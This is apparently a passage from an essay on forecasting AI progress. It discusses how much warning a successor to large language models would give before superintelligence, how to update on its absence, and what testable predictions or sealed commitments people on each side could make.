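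Competitions like this can still help, because a strict limit on money and data gives a small, unusual system a chance to stand out before anyone has scaled it up. The 2025 entries had to work at about $0.20 per puzzle, while Astra's best run on ARC-AGI-3 cost almost $19,000. The experiment on zero could also help identify such systems at very little cost. If LLMs of a certain size need a hundred examples to learn the idea, a new learning algorithm that needs only three would deserve attention, even if it couldn't write a sentence.

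### The warning problem

The absence of a promising successor today is weaker evidence than it seems. If Byrnes is right that a successor would look irrelevant until two years or less before superintelligence, one that arrives in 2030 might well still look irrelevant in December 2026.

The lack of a visible successor today is stronger evidence against one arriving soon if a successor would be visible long before it arrived. Suppose that, before considering this evidence, someone gives a successor a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2030, spread evenly over 2027 to 2030. If a successor would look impressive for a year beforehand, its absence today rules out only an arrival in 2027, and the chance falls to about 16%. With two years' warning it falls to about 11%, and with a few weeks' warning it hardly falls at all. Only someone who expects at least four years' warning can now rule out a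 successor by the end of 2030.

The evidence gets stronger as the deadline approaches. If there would be a year's warning, a successor due by the end of 2030 has to look impressive by the end of 2029. If nothing does by then, this person should drop the idea. If there would be only a few weeks' warning, they could go on expecting a successor until the last months of 2030.

Seeing a small sign also changes the estimate more than not seeing one. In the example with a 40% chance of an early system in one case and 10% in the other, seeing the system raised the probability of the successor from 25% to 58%, but not seeing it would lower that probability only to 19%. A person who keeps looking and finds nothing will slowly become more sceptical.

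Genewein and colleagues suggest tracking how far AI has automated AI research, a modest step that they think could greatly improve forecasts. They think progress under the current paradigm may reach its natural limits by the end of the decade, or may continue without major obstacles until at least then. Their indicators would give some warning if LLMs were about to improve themselves rapidly or were starting to be used to search for a replacement. They would give much less warning if three people found that replacement using a toy model and ten chips.

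### Predictions that could fail

A view that predicts no early signs is hard to test in advance. Suppose one person expects a sudden successor in 2030 and another expects none before 2060. If 2027, 2028 and 2029 pass without any sign of one, both will have seen what they expected. The first person's view makes a clear prediction about 2030, but three quiet years are no reason to believe it. Any confidence in it has to come from the arguments for a sudden successor.

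People who hold this view can still commit to predictions about LLMs. Byrnes has already said what he expects from a model that has never seen linear algebra. He could also specify how large the model may be, how long it may think, whether its weights may change and what score would count as success. Without these details, the model might fail only because it was weak, and a critic could explain away a success by saying the textbooks made the task too easy.

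People who hold both views could also describe what a successor to large language models should do before it becomes impressive. They might predict, for example, that a small early version, trained on no human text, will learn a series of unfamiliar games, needing fewer moves to learn each one than the last. If they think even this will come only in the final months before superintelligence, they should say so and accept that experiments can't support their view before then.

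Some people who hold both views may not want to describe a promising algorithm in public, for commercial reasons or because they think it is dangerous. They could leave a sealed prediction with someone both sides trust, to be opened on an agreed date. This wouldn't persuade anyone today, but it would prevent the prediction from being changed later.

People who expect LLMs to become superintelligent by 2030 should make commitments too. Otherwise they can blame every failure on a flaw that the next model won't have. They could name a piece of open-ended research that LLMs should be able to do without help by the end of 2028, choose the judges now, and write down how much they will lower their 2030 forecast if the judges reject the work.
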